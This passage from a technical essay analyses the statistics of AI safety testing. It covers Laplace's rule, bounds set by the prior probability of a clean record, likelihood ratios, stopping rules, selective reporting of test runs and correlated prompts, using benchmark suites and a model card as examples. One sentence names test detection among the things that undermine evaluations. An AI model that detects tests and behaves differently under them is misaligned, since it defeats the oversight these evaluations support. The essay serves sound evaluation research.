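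The evaluator still has to choose s, and setting it to 1 instead of 2 roughly halves the upper limit. A more serious objection is that the interval can be too wide to help with a decision. An interval from zero to one in 261 for the chance that the next output fails may be narrow enough. But under the same set of priors, the chance of no failure in a million further uses ranges from one in 3.7 million to practically 100%.

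If releasing the system looks better under some of these priors and worse under others, the theory gives no reason to prefer either choice. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz regard indecision as natural for someone who has learned little about a problem. But a developer still has to release the system or hold it back, and holding it back is also a decision with drawbacks. To choose, the developer needs either a rule, such as preparing for the worst case, or more evidence, because 520 trials are too few to distinguish between low failure rates.

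## Whether the probability of the observed record matters

An evaluator's prior determines both the prediction after a clean test and *q*, the probability that the test would be clean. *q* is about 50% under Haldane's prior and 0.19% under Laplace's. The Bayesian calculation divides by *q*, so *q* limits what an evaluator can consistently predict about the next output. Evaluators with the same *q* can still make widely different predictions.

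### The prediction as a ratio

The probability of a failure, given the record, is a conditional probability:

P(next trial fails | record) = P(record, then a failure) ÷ P(record).

Both probabilities on the right come from the opinion the evaluator held before the test. Under the uniform prior, 520 clean trials have probability 1/521 and 521 clean trials have probability 1/522. The difference is the probability of 520 passes followed by a failure:

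1/521 − 1/522 = 1/(521 × 522).

Dividing this difference by 1/521 gives Laplace's prediction of 1/522. The same calculation works for any prior. If qₙ is the probability of n clean trials, the predicted probability that the next trial fails is 1 − qₙ₊₁/qₙ. This is the proportion by which q falls when the record grows by one clean trial, and it can be as small when q is small as when q is large.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, use a ratio of this kind for physical components. If a buyer tests components from a large stock and discards any that fail, q is the share that passes. A low share means the buyer must test many components to find one that passes, but the quality of the accepted components depends on how many of them fail later.

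Suppose one of 520 outputs fails. The evaluator can describe this record in two ways. "Output 37 failed and the other 519 passed" has probability 1/(521 × 520) under the uniform prior. "One output in 520 failed" covers 520 such records, so its probability is 1/521. Adding a failure on the next trial multiplies either probability by 2/522, so the predicted probability of that failure is one in 261 under both descriptions. In general, the number of possible orders of k failures in n trials, C(n, k), appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The evaluator only has to use the same description in both, since dividing the probability of the exact sequence followed by a failure by the probability of the count would give one in 135,720.

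Zabell quotes a general rule of succession from de Finetti's 1937 essay that holds for every finite exchangeable sequence. After a clean record it reduces to

P(next trial fails) = 1 ÷ (1 + (n + 1)R),

where R is the probability of no failures in n + 1 trials divided by the probability of exactly one. Laplace's rule makes the two equally probable, so R = 1 and the prediction is 1/522. An evaluator who considers no failures ten times as probable as one predicts failure with probability one in 5,211. It makes no difference whether the two probabilities were 50% and 5% or 0.5% and 0.05%, although q is 100 times larger in the first case.

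### How far q limits the prediction

An evaluator who was nearly certain that a test would show no failures can't consistently expect a failure on the next trial after a clean test. Under infinite exchangeability, the evaluator can calculate the exact upper limit on the predicted probability of that failure.

Let Y = (1 − θ)ⁿ, the probability of n clean trials at failure rate θ. The average of Y over the prior is q, and the probability of n + 1 clean trials is the average of Y raised to the power (n + 1)/n. Because this power is greater than one, its graph curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that the average of an upward-curving function is at least the function of the average, so the probability of n + 1 clean trials is at least q^((n+1)/n). Dividing by q shows that the next trial passes with probability at least q^(1/n), and therefore

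P(next trial fails | n clean trials) ≤ 1 − q^(1/n).

In a second proof, q is the product of n successive predicted probabilities of a pass. Fortini and Petrone use this decomposition to build models directly from predictions. Under infinite exchangeability, a pass never raises the predicted chance of failure, so each of the n factors is at most the probability that trial n + 1 passes. That probability raised to the power n is therefore at least q, which is the same bound.

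Let q be the probability given, before testing, to all 520 trials being clean. After 520 clean trials, the highest possible predicted probability of failure on the next trial is 0.02% if q was 0.9, 0.13% if it was 0.5, and 0.57% if it was 0.05. Even if q was one in a million, the prediction can be no higher than 2.6%.

At q = 0.05 the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or one in 174, which is also the 95% upper confidence limit. The frequentist limit is therefore also an upper bound on the Bayesian probability of failure on the next trial, under any prior that gave the clean record a probability of at least 5%. Someone who gave the record a lower probability can exceed the limit. For example, a person certain that the system fails once in 100 uses gave the record a probability of 0.5%, and still predicts failure with a probability of one in 100.

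The probability that the failure rate is below the limit after a clean test depends on q, the probability the evaluator gave to a clean test beforehand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates it as the probability that the rate is below the limit and the test is clean, divided by q. Systems with rates above the limit pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the probability of such a rate after a clean test is less than 0.05/q. That bound is 10% for an evaluator with q = 0.5, but 100% for one with q = 0.05, which is no restriction. A clean test therefore doesn't by itself make it 95% probable that the rate is below the limit.

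### Equal q, different predictions

Suppose one evaluator is certain that a system fails once in 751 uses. Another thinks the system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail every time. Before testing, both give 520 trials without a failure a probability q of 50%. After such a test, the first evaluator still predicts a failure rate of one in 751, the highest prediction possible for this q, while the second predicts zero.

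Every prediction in between is possible too. An evaluator might assign 52.7% probability to a failure rate of one in 10,000 and 47.3% to a system that always fails. Then q is again 50%, but the clean test rules out the system that always fails, so the prediction is one in 10,000.

The table applies the bound to five opinions from the running example.

| Opinion before the test | q | Highest prediction q allows | Actual prediction |
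|---|---|---|---|
| Nine to one for a rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 | 91.4% | 1 in 5,770 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Even odds on the same two rates | 77.2% | 1 in 2,010 | 1 in 2,240 |
| Haldane's prior | 50.1% | 1 in 753 | 1 in 272,484 |
| Jeffreys's prior | 2.5% | 1 in 141 | 1 in 1,042 |
| Laplace's uniform prior | 0.19% | 1 in 84 | 1 in 522 |

The bound is close to the prediction for the two evaluators who consider only low failure rates, since the test could teach them little. It is far too high for Haldane's prior, which includes both a failure rate of zero and rates up to 100%. Haldane's prior has a lower q than either of those evaluators but makes by far the most optimistic prediction, so a less probable record doesn't always lead to a more pessimistic prediction.

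The failure rate predicted before the test does not determine q either. In an example from Strigini and Wright, a system whose failure rate is almost certainly one in 10,000 has a 90.5% probability of surviving 1,000 demands. Another system has an average failure rate of one in 100, a hundred times worse, but it is almost certainly either perfect or completely broken, and its probability of surviving the same number of demands is close to 99%.

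By Jensen's inequality, the probability that m further uses are all clean is at least q^(m/n). A second clean test of the same length is therefore at least as probable as the first. For a million uses the exponent is 1,923, so the bound is close to zero unless q is very close to 1. For the bound to reach 50%, q would have to be at least 99.96%, and an evaluator with a q that high had almost no doubt for the test to remove.

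### When only one trial remains

These bounds assume that the trials could continue indefinitely. Suppose instead that a developer has stored 521 outputs, and an evaluator checks 520 of them in random order and finds no harm. The 521 trials are exchangeable, but no further trials exist.

There are 521 possible records with exactly one failure, and exchangeability gives each the same probability, x. One of them is the clean test followed by a failure. In the other 520, the failure occurs during the test, so their total probability, 520x, can't exceed 1 − q. Hence x is at most (1 − q)/520. Dividing by q gives, for any n,

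P(next trial fails | n clean trials) ≤ (1 − q)/(nq),

as long as the right-hand side is below 1. Otherwise q sets no limit.

With q = 0.9 the bound is 0.021%, almost the same as in the infinite case. With q = 0.05 it is 3.7%, more than six times the infinite bound for the same q. At q = 1/521 it reaches 100%, because if the evaluator knows that exactly one of the 521 stored outputs is harmful, 520 clean checks prove that it is the last one. The infinite bound suits a released chatbot better, since the chatbot has no fixed number of uses.

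### A guarantee that holds only before the test

The same counting argument also gives a limit that doesn't involve q. The 521 records with a single failure are equally probable, and at most one of them can occur, so none can have a probability above 1/521. For every exchangeable opinion, whatever the prior,

P(n clean trials, then a failure) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

This bound concerns a different probability from Laplace's rule, although it looks like that rule without a prior. Before the test, the probability of 520 passes followed by a failure is at most one in 521. Once the 520 passes have happened, the probability that the next trial fails can be much larger, because it equals the earlier probability divided by q, the probability of 520 passes. In the example of 521 stored outputs with one known to be harmful, the probability before the test is exactly one in 521, but after 520 passes the next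 trial is certain to fail.

Conformal prediction, which adds error guarantees to any model's predictions, extends this argument to graded scores. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates the standard proof, which uses ranks. If an evaluator scores 520 test outputs and the next output for harmfulness, and all 521 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 521. The chance that it is worse than every test score is therefore one in 521, or less if scores can tie. According to Vovk, conformal methods can make informative predictions after n trials only at error rates of at least 1/(n + 1). An evaluator would therefore need at least 9,999 earlier trials to rule out a failure on the next one with a guaranteed error rate of one in 10,000.

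*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds on average over both the earlier data and the new case. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance because a hospital with an unlucky set of earlier cases may still get poor predictions. It instead recommends a less familiar guarantee that accounts for the particular set of earlier cases. An AI developer with a single test record has the same problem as the hospital.

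Infinite exchangeability sets a still lower limit on the probability, judged before the test, of n passes and then a failure. At a known failure rate θ, this probability is θ(1 − θ)ⁿ, which is highest when θ = 1/(n + 1). For 520 trials, that rate is one in 521 and the maximum probability is about one in 1,415. Averaging over a prior on θ can't give a higher probability. The probability falls at higher failure rates because the system usually fails during the test, and at lower rates because it is less likely to fail on the next use.

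In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive the continuous-time version for software faults. A fault that causes failures at rate λ has probability e^(−λt) of causing none during a time t. If developers fix every fault as soon as it causes a failure, the fault's average contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λt), which never exceeds 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the limit is N/(et). Bishop and Bloomfield checked this against an experiment on a set of three programs with 31 known faults, and most of the observed times between failures were longer than the calculated worst case. In practice, developers would have to estimate N.

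Their average includes the cases in which testing exposes the fault and the developers remove it. A fault that remains after time t still causes failures at its original rate λ, however high that is. The limit therefore applies to testing and repair as a whole, so an evaluator who learns that a particular fault has survived can no longer rely on the limit.

### Whether only the counts matter

A frequency theorist may object that the prediction should depend on the number of trials and failures, and that nobody's earlier opinion of the record affects the system. The objection is right about the record, because under exchangeability only its counts affect the prediction. Being told q adds nothing for an evaluator who knows the prior and the counts, which already determine q.

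But the counts alone don't determine the prediction, since the five opinions in the table lead to very different predictions from the same counts.

A rule can imply a value for q even if q doesn't appear in it. Under the straight rule, further passes are certain after the first one, so for anyone who bets by it, a clean record of any length is exactly as probable as a pass on the first trial. The rule's prediction of zero follows from the probabilities it implies for clean records, just as Laplace's prediction of 1/522 follows from those his rule implies. A frequentist can avoid this implication by treating k/n as an estimate of the rate and declining to bet on it, but then the straight rule no longer gives a prediction for the next output.

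### Why every long record is improbable

Almost any long and varied record has a tiny probability, so a very small q does not by itself discredit the assumptions behind it or make dividing by it unsafe. For example, every sequence of 520 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in 3.4 × 10¹⁵⁶, and one of them has to occur.

The low probability of the observed record does not make the prediction worse. Suppose 260 of 520 outputs fail. Under the uniform prior, that exact record has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸. The same record followed by another failure has half that probability, so the chance of a failure on the next trial is 1/2.

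In 1948 Warren Weaver proposed a "surprise index" to separate surprising events from merely improbable ones. It divides the average probability of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its own probability, by the probability of the outcome that occurred. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) approximates this average for counts of rare events. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the most probable number of failures in a million uses is 100, which has a probability of only 4%. The average is about 2.8%, so the index is 0.7, and exactly 100 failures is less surprising than a typical result.

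The index depends on how the evaluator groups the outcomes. Suppose someone is certain that a coin is fair and sees 520 heads in a row. The index is 1 if each exact sequence counts as a separate outcome, because all sequences are equally probable. It is about 10¹⁵⁵ if outcomes are grouped by the number of heads. The prediction for the next toss is 1/2 under either grouping, because the number of possible orders cancels out of the calculation.

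A low q is a reason to doubt a hypothesis only if a rival worth considering gave the record a much higher probability. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) discusses this use of the probability of the data, which machine-learning researchers call the marginal likelihood. One of its examples is Mercury's orbit. General relativity allowed few possible orbits, so it gave the observed one a higher probability than did more flexible explanations, such as an undiscovered planet.

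Lotfi and colleagues argue that the probability a hypothesis gives the observed record, called its marginal likelihood, does not measure how well the hypothesis predicts after learning from the data. They find cases in which neural networks with a higher marginal likelihood predict new data worse. In the clean test, someone certain of a failure rate of one in 200 gives the record a probability of 7.4%, about 38 times as much as Laplace's rule does. Yet that person still predicts one in 200 afterwards, while Laplace's rule predicts one in 522, which is closer if the true rate is one in 10,000.

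Laplace's rule gives the record a low probability mainly because it starts from even odds of failure. The first 22 trials alone reduce the probability of a clean record to 1/23, and the other 498 reduce it by only about the same factor again. As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose calculating the probability of the later data given the early data. Given the first 260 clean trials, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 50% to the remaining 260 being clean, compared with 27% for the person certain that the failure rate is one in 200.

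## Likelihood ratios and stopping rules

Evaluators with different priors can still agree on how far a test should shift the odds between two failure rates. Bayes' theorem divides the posterior probability of every rate by the same q, so q cancels when an evaluator compares two of them. This leaves

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the trial record at one failure rate divided by its probability at another. It doesn't require a prior, but the evaluator has to choose the two rates.

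### How far a clean record shifts the odds

Kaur compares a failure rate p with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Each pass multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), so n clean trials multiply them by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

In 520 trials without a failure, the likelihood ratio of a 0.1% failure rate to a 0.05% rate is 0.77. An evaluator who started with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 43.5%.

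The lower the two rates, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence for either rate. The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean trials needed to cut the odds in favor of the higher rate.

| Rates compared | Odds cut by half | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
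| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives the required shift from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. For example, a regulator might start with even odds and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean record can't halve the odds once the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence.

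These figures depend on both failure rates being compared. Shifting the odds tenfold against a rate of 1% takes 230 clean trials if the alternative is one in a million, 458 if it is 0.5%, and 2,281 if it is 0.9%. A perfect system is the easiest alternative to distinguish, but shifting the odds tenfold toward it and against a rate of 0.01% still takes 23,025 clean trials.

A likelihood ratio between two failure rates also can't show that either is close to the true rate. Five failures in 520 trials favor 0.1% over 0.05% by 25 to one, but they favor 1% over 0.1% by more than 900 to one.

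### One failure compared with a clean record

When one failure rate is twice the other, each failure doubles the odds in favor of the higher rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 1,386 passes to offset the evidence from one failure. Kaur asks whether a clean record or a single failure would be stronger evidence after 520 trials. The next table restates the answers as odds.

| Rates compared | 520 clean trials | One failure in 520 trials |
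|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

One failure and no failures are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.133%, or one in 750. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials, and for 100,000 trials it is about one in 144,000.

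Kaur presents the clean record's advantage at higher rates as a finding in favor of benchmarks. But when the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. A system that fails 1% of the time would average 5.2 failures in 520 trials, so one failure is well below what that rate predicts. A clean record is stronger evidence for the lower rate because zero is even further below that average.

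A failure that evaluators can reproduce is also evidence about whether the system can produce the harmful output at all. If the evaluators' procedure has a 1% chance of reporting such an output from a system that can't produce it, the likelihood ratio in favor of the system being able to produce it is up to 100 to one. When failures are rare, a clean test barely changes the odds that the system can produce the output. Kaur warns against comparing the ratio for a reproduced failure with the one for a clean record, because they concern different pairs of hypotheses.

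### Attack campaigns and the audit of eight test suites

The same formula applies to *red teaming*, in which people or programs actively try to make a system fail. The two rates are then the chances that an attack succeeds against an unsafe system and against a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed attack favors the conclusion that the system is safe by nine to one. With a fixed set of prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to reach the same ratio. A high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test informative, because if the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both systems, its failure is no evidence either way. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration.

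To estimate the first rate, evaluators can try the attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply, evaluators have to count the whole campaign as one trial.

Kaur's audit uses simulation to estimate the chance that each of eight widely used test suites would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models. The chance is 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). Raising it to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

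The suites are better suited to the easier task of ruling out a high failure rate for one model. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5% when the true rate is 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed when the true rate is 0.1%. At that lower rate, a model would get through all 313 StrongREJECT prompts without a failure 73.1% of the time.

Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common failures and far too small for rare ones. Whether they are adequate for common failures depends on the standard, since HarmBench and StrongREJECT are both too small for a tenfold shift at a 1% failure rate. The audit doesn't rank the suites by quality, because it assumes the failure rates and uses only the number of prompts from each suite. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe and check whether a model refuses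 too often, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The calculations assume independent prompts, and they describe deployment only if the prompts resemble real use.

### A failure on trial 521

Suppose the first 520 trials pass and trial 521 fails. The evaluator's *stopping rule*, the plan for ending the test, may have been to run exactly 521 trials or to test until the first failure. The outputs are the same under both rules, but the 95% upper confidence limits differ.

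If the evaluator planned 521 trials, the limit is the failure rate at which there is a 5% probability of seeing at most one failure. This is about 0.91%, or one in 110, almost the same as the limit for one failure in 520 trials.

If the evaluator planned to stop at the first failure, only the number of trials can vary. The limit is then the failure rate at which the test has a 5% probability of lasting at least 521 trials. To last that long, the first 520 trials must all pass, so the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174, the same as after a planned test of 520 trials with no failures.

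Laplace's rule predicts failure on the next trial with probability 2/523, or about one in 262, whether the test was planned to run for 521 trials or to stop at the first failure. In a planned test of 521 trials, the single failure could come on any trial, so the probability of exactly one failure is 521 × θ(1 − θ)⁵²⁰. If the test stops at the first failure, the probability that this comes on trial 521 is θ(1 − θ)⁵²⁰. The extra factor of 521 counts the trials on which the failure could come, and it cancels from the prediction.

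### The likelihood principle

According to the *likelihood principle*, two records carry the same evidence about the failure rate if their likelihoods differ only by a factor that is the same at every rate. Here that factor is 521, so every likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. Confidence limits violate the principle because they depend on the probabilities of results that didn't occur, such as no failures in 521 trials or a wait of 600 trials.

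Bayesians follow the likelihood principle automatically if they choose their prior without regard to the test plan (Berger and Wolpert, 1988, *The Likelihood Principle*). Some standard priors do depend on the plan. Jeffreys's method gives a prior with half an imaginary failure for a test of fixed length, but with none for a test that stops at the first failure. If the only failure in 521 trials comes on the last one, the predicted chance of failure on the next trial is one in 348 with the first prior and one in 522 with the second.

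In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that many frequentists accept, conditionality and sufficiency. Under *conditionality*, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment actually run matters. David Cox had illustrated this idea with two measuring instruments, one far more precise than the other. Once scientists know which instrument they used, the precision of the other seems irrelevant. Under *sufficiency*, two results of one experiment carry the same evidence if they differ only in a detail that provides no information about the unknown rate.

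Birnbaum's proof, applied to the failure on trial 521, has four steps:

1. Imagine that a coin toss decides between planning 521 trials and testing until the first failure.
2. By conditionality, each plan's result carries the same evidence whether the evaluator chose the plan directly or by a coin toss.
3. In the coin-toss experiment, "one failure in 521 planned trials" is 521 times as probable as "first failure on trial 521", whatever the failure rate. Learning which of the two occurred therefore provides no information about the rate, and by sufficiency they carry the same evidence.
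4. The two results therefore also carry the same evidence without the coin toss.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. An evaluator who regards 0.91% and 0.57% as different evidence about the failure rate must therefore reject one of the two principles or find a mistake in the proof.

### Objections to Birnbaum's proof

Durbin (1970) restricts conditionality to the details that sufficiency keeps. If the evidence depends only on those details, an evaluator can discard the rest of the record. In the coin-toss experiment, the discarded part includes which plan produced the result, so the evaluator can no longer use the plan in step 2. The proof then fails, as Evans notes in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014). Peña and Berger reply in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) that such restrictions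 don't give frequentists a complete rule, because several ways of conditioning can satisfy them and lead to different error rates.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014) that the proof uses the coin toss inconsistently. Conditionality requires a frequentist to calculate with the plan actually used, but step 3 makes the two results equivalent only if the frequentist averages over both plans. On this view, an evaluator can accept both principles and still report 0.91% for one plan and 0.57% for the other.

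Dawid replied in the 2014 discussion that Mayo's version of conditionality isn't Birnbaum's, so Birnbaum's original proof still holds. Peña and Berger say the difference is in sufficiency, which Mayo applies to the output of a statistical method and Birnbaum applied to the conclusion a person finally draws. Under Birnbaum's version, reporting two different limits for the results in step 3 violates sufficiency. The dispute is therefore mainly about which version a frequentist has to accept.

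Evans (2013) objects in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* that the theorem leaves out a necessary assumption and that its result depends on a known flaw in conditionality. An experiment can contain more than one chance event unrelated to the unknown rate, and a frequentist who conditions on different ones can get different measures of accuracy for the same record. Treating all of these as equivalent goes further than many frequentists intended when they accepted conditionality.

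The mathematics is now settled for experiments with finitely many possible results and rates. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, verified the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. They also proved that a strong form of conditionality is enough without sufficiency, since four conditioning steps can connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. They write that it remains open whether "same evidence" should behave like equality, so that it carries over from each step to the next.

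Birnbaum eventually rejected the likelihood principle. Mayo quotes him later calling it "the monster of the likelihood axiom" and complaining that it doesn't let people control how often they misinterpret data. A frequentist can make that complaint without disputing the proof. Gandenberger, who defends Birnbaum's reasoning in *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof* (2013), considers this a better response than disputing it. His *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* advises caution about using such proofs against frequentist methods. An evaluator could accept that the two results are equal evidence about this system and still use different limits to control a release policy's error rate.

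### Should the stopping rule count?

The main argument for ignoring the stopping rule is that the evaluator's intentions didn't affect the outputs. Berger and Wolpert describe a scientist whose 100 observations have a mean two standard errors from zero, which is normally significant at the 5% level. A statistician then learns that the scientist would have collected 100 more if the result had not been significant. Allowing for this possible second test raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.18, so the same data are no longer significant.

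The scientist collects the extra 100 observations and reaches 2.2 standard errors. After a disappointing result, the scientist would have continued if a grant were renewed, so the statistician can't reach a conclusion until the funding decision is made. Ignoring the stopping rule avoids this problem. It also lets evaluators analyze old tests whose plans nobody recorded, and stop early if the outputs become dangerous.

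A Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule only if the reason for stopping carries no information about the failure rate beyond what is in the record. If an evaluator stops because another team has privately reported a harmful output, that report is also evidence, and a Bayesian has to include it.

The opposing argument is that people can choose a stopping rule to get the answer they want. Suppose a system fails once in 174 uses. A planned test of 520 trials has a 5% chance of finding no failures, which would give an upper limit just below the true rate. If the test finds one failure, the developer could run 304 more trials and, if they all pass, calculate the limit as if 824 trials had been planned from the start. That limit would also be just below the true rate. This second chance raises the probability of a falsely low limit from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer can keep extending the test indefinitely,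 a limit calculated this way will eventually fall below the true rate of any system that sometimes fails.

The straight rule's estimates are also no longer accurate on average. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, testing until the first failure gives an average estimate of about one in 145, because early failures produce very high estimates. A frequentist can correct for both problems, but only if they know the plan for when to stop testing.

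Berger and Wolpert answer that these results are misleading only by frequentist standards. Bayesian predictions remain correct on average under any such stopping rule if the systems' failure rates follow the prior. Likelihood ratios also offer some protection without a prior. If one of two rates is true, the likelihood ratio in favor of the other has an average of 1 after any number of trials. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is therefore at most one in ten, however long the evaluator continues. This bound holds only if the evaluator chooses both rates before the test.

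Those who agree with Mayo can reply that nobody knows whether the prior is right. Berger and Wolpert themselves describe a stopping rule under which a common Bayesian interval never contains zero, even when zero is the true value. The stopping rule is still irrelevant to predicting one system's next output, because exchangeability and the prior already determine the prediction. But a regulator who wants a fixed error rate for every possible system needs to know the stopping rule, because it changes how often the procedure errs.

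### Discarded and unreported runs

A stopping rule determines how many trials are in the record, but readers still see every trial that was run. If a developer leaves out bad runs, both Bayesian and frequentist calculations based on the record give wrong results.

Suppose a test of 523 trials finds three failures, but the developer discards them as technical errors and reports 520 trials with no failures. Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure on the next trial at one in 522 using the reported record, but one in 131 using the full one. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57% for the reported record and about 1.5% for the full one.

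Leaving out whole tests has a similar effect. If a developer runs ten separate 520-trial tests and publishes only a clean one, the chance of having a clean test to publish is more than 99.9%, whether the system fails once in 1,000 uses or half as often. The published result therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, not 0.77. The likelihood principle doesn't justify ignoring the selection, because the relevant likelihood is the probability that the developer would publish such a result. Readers can calculate that probability only if they know about all ten tests.

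Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before deciding on a release. A public plan makes missing tests easier to notice and gives frequentists the stopping rule they need. Developers would also have to publish exact counts of failures and trials, which they rarely do. In a preliminary review of nine documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with both counts.

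## When test trials and deployment are not exchangeable

Readers can predict deployment failures badly even when a developer publishes every run of a test. The rule of succession treats tested and later outputs as exchangeable, and a confidence limit applies to deployment only if the failure rate stays the same. Repeated prompts, new kinds of input, test detection, patient attackers and many-step tasks all break these assumptions. Bayesian models can account for each problem, but they need numbers that the test doesn't provide.

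### Several trials from one prompt or template

Related trials, such as responses to the same prompt or to paraphrases of one template, tend to fail together. Two related trials are therefore more likely to both fail than two unrelated trials, so the trials are not exchangeable.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) gives an example from AI agents that use software tools. The model mistral-24b completed 208 runs in 20 groups, each of which repeated a single task. All 26 damaging runs were in three groups of 16 runs, which had 12, 10 and 4 damaging runs. The overall frequency of 12.5% is far too low for the worst task and too high for most of the others. At the worst task's observed rate, a single run would have had a one-in-four chance of causing no damage.

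De Finetti's *partial exchangeability* fits such cases. The evaluator judges that reordering the trials within a group doesn't change the probability of the record, but doesn't allow swaps between groups. Fortini and Petrone give the matching representation theorem. If every group could continue forever, each group j has its own failure rate θⱼ, and

P(record) = ∫ ∏ⱼ θⱼ^kⱼ (1 − θⱼ)^(nⱼ−kⱼ) dμ(θ₁, …, θ_M),

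where kⱼ and nⱼ are the failures and trials in group j, and μ is a joint prior over all M rates.

The joint prior determines how much a result in one group changes the prediction for another. The trials are fully exchangeable if the prior makes all the rates equal, but if it makes them independent, results from one group don't change the predictions for the others. Fortini and Petrone use the example of hospitals that give patients the same treatment. A statistician who knows of no relevant difference between the hospitals can treat the hospitals themselves as exchangeable. If the hospitals give different doses, the prior should make the rates similar where the doses are similar.

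The *beta-binomial model* is a simple compromise between equal and unrelated rates. Each group's rate is a separate draw from one Beta(a, b) distribution. The average failure rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two trials in a group is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that m trials in one group are all clean is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

Kaur's shortcut for paraphrases divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25. In groups of 25, 520 trials therefore count as about 153 independent ones. If all the trials are clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.94%, compared with 0.57% if all 520 were independent.

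The shortcut is designed for the variance of an observed frequency, and it overcorrects for this record of no failures. If the 520 trials form 20 groups of 25 and one group of 20, again with a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives an upper limit of 1.16%, or one in 86. The record is then equivalent to about 258 independent trials, compared with 153 under the shortcut.

Grouping can also make an ordinary 95% confidence limit fall below the true failure rate more than 5% of the time. With these groups, a system that fails once in 100 uses on average has a 7.5% chance of a clean test, instead of 0.5% with independent trials. Each clean test gives an ordinary limit of 0.57%, which is below the true rate of 1%. The straight rule is still correct on average, but its estimates vary more from test to test.

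Laplace's rule fails in a different way, because it makes the same prediction for every future output. Suppose an evaluator knows that a = 0.09 and b = 8.91, which gives an average failure rate of one in 100 and a correlation of 0.1. After 25 clean trials in one group, the next trial from that group fails with probability 0.09/34, or about one in 378. A trial from a new group still fails with probability one in 100. An evaluator who is unsure of a and b can learn something about new groups from old ones, but only slowly by repeating the same prompts.

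The beta-binomial model therefore corrects the calculation but requires an assumed value for the correlation. The evaluator can't estimate this value from a clean record, because there are no failures to show clustering. If the correlation is zero, the upper limit is 0.57%. As the correlation approaches one, each group counts as a single trial, and the limit approaches 13%. The evaluator has to take the correlation from an earlier test that found failures and assume that it still applies.

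The Claude 2 model card reports failures but leaves the failure rate per response uncertain. It gives the number of flagged prompts, four out of 328, but not how many of the five responses to each one were harmful. Kaur notes that, according to the card, about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were affected, which means two or three out of five. If each of the other three flagged prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the total is between 5 and 18 out of 1,640, or 0.30% to 1.10%. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is below that range.

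If the total is 5, the correlation between responses to the same prompt is about 0.1, and the shortcut makes the 1,640 responses equivalent to roughly 1,180 independent ones. If the total is 18, the correlation is about 0.9 and the equivalent number is roughly 350. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of harmful responses for each flagged prompt.

### Inputs that the test rarely includes

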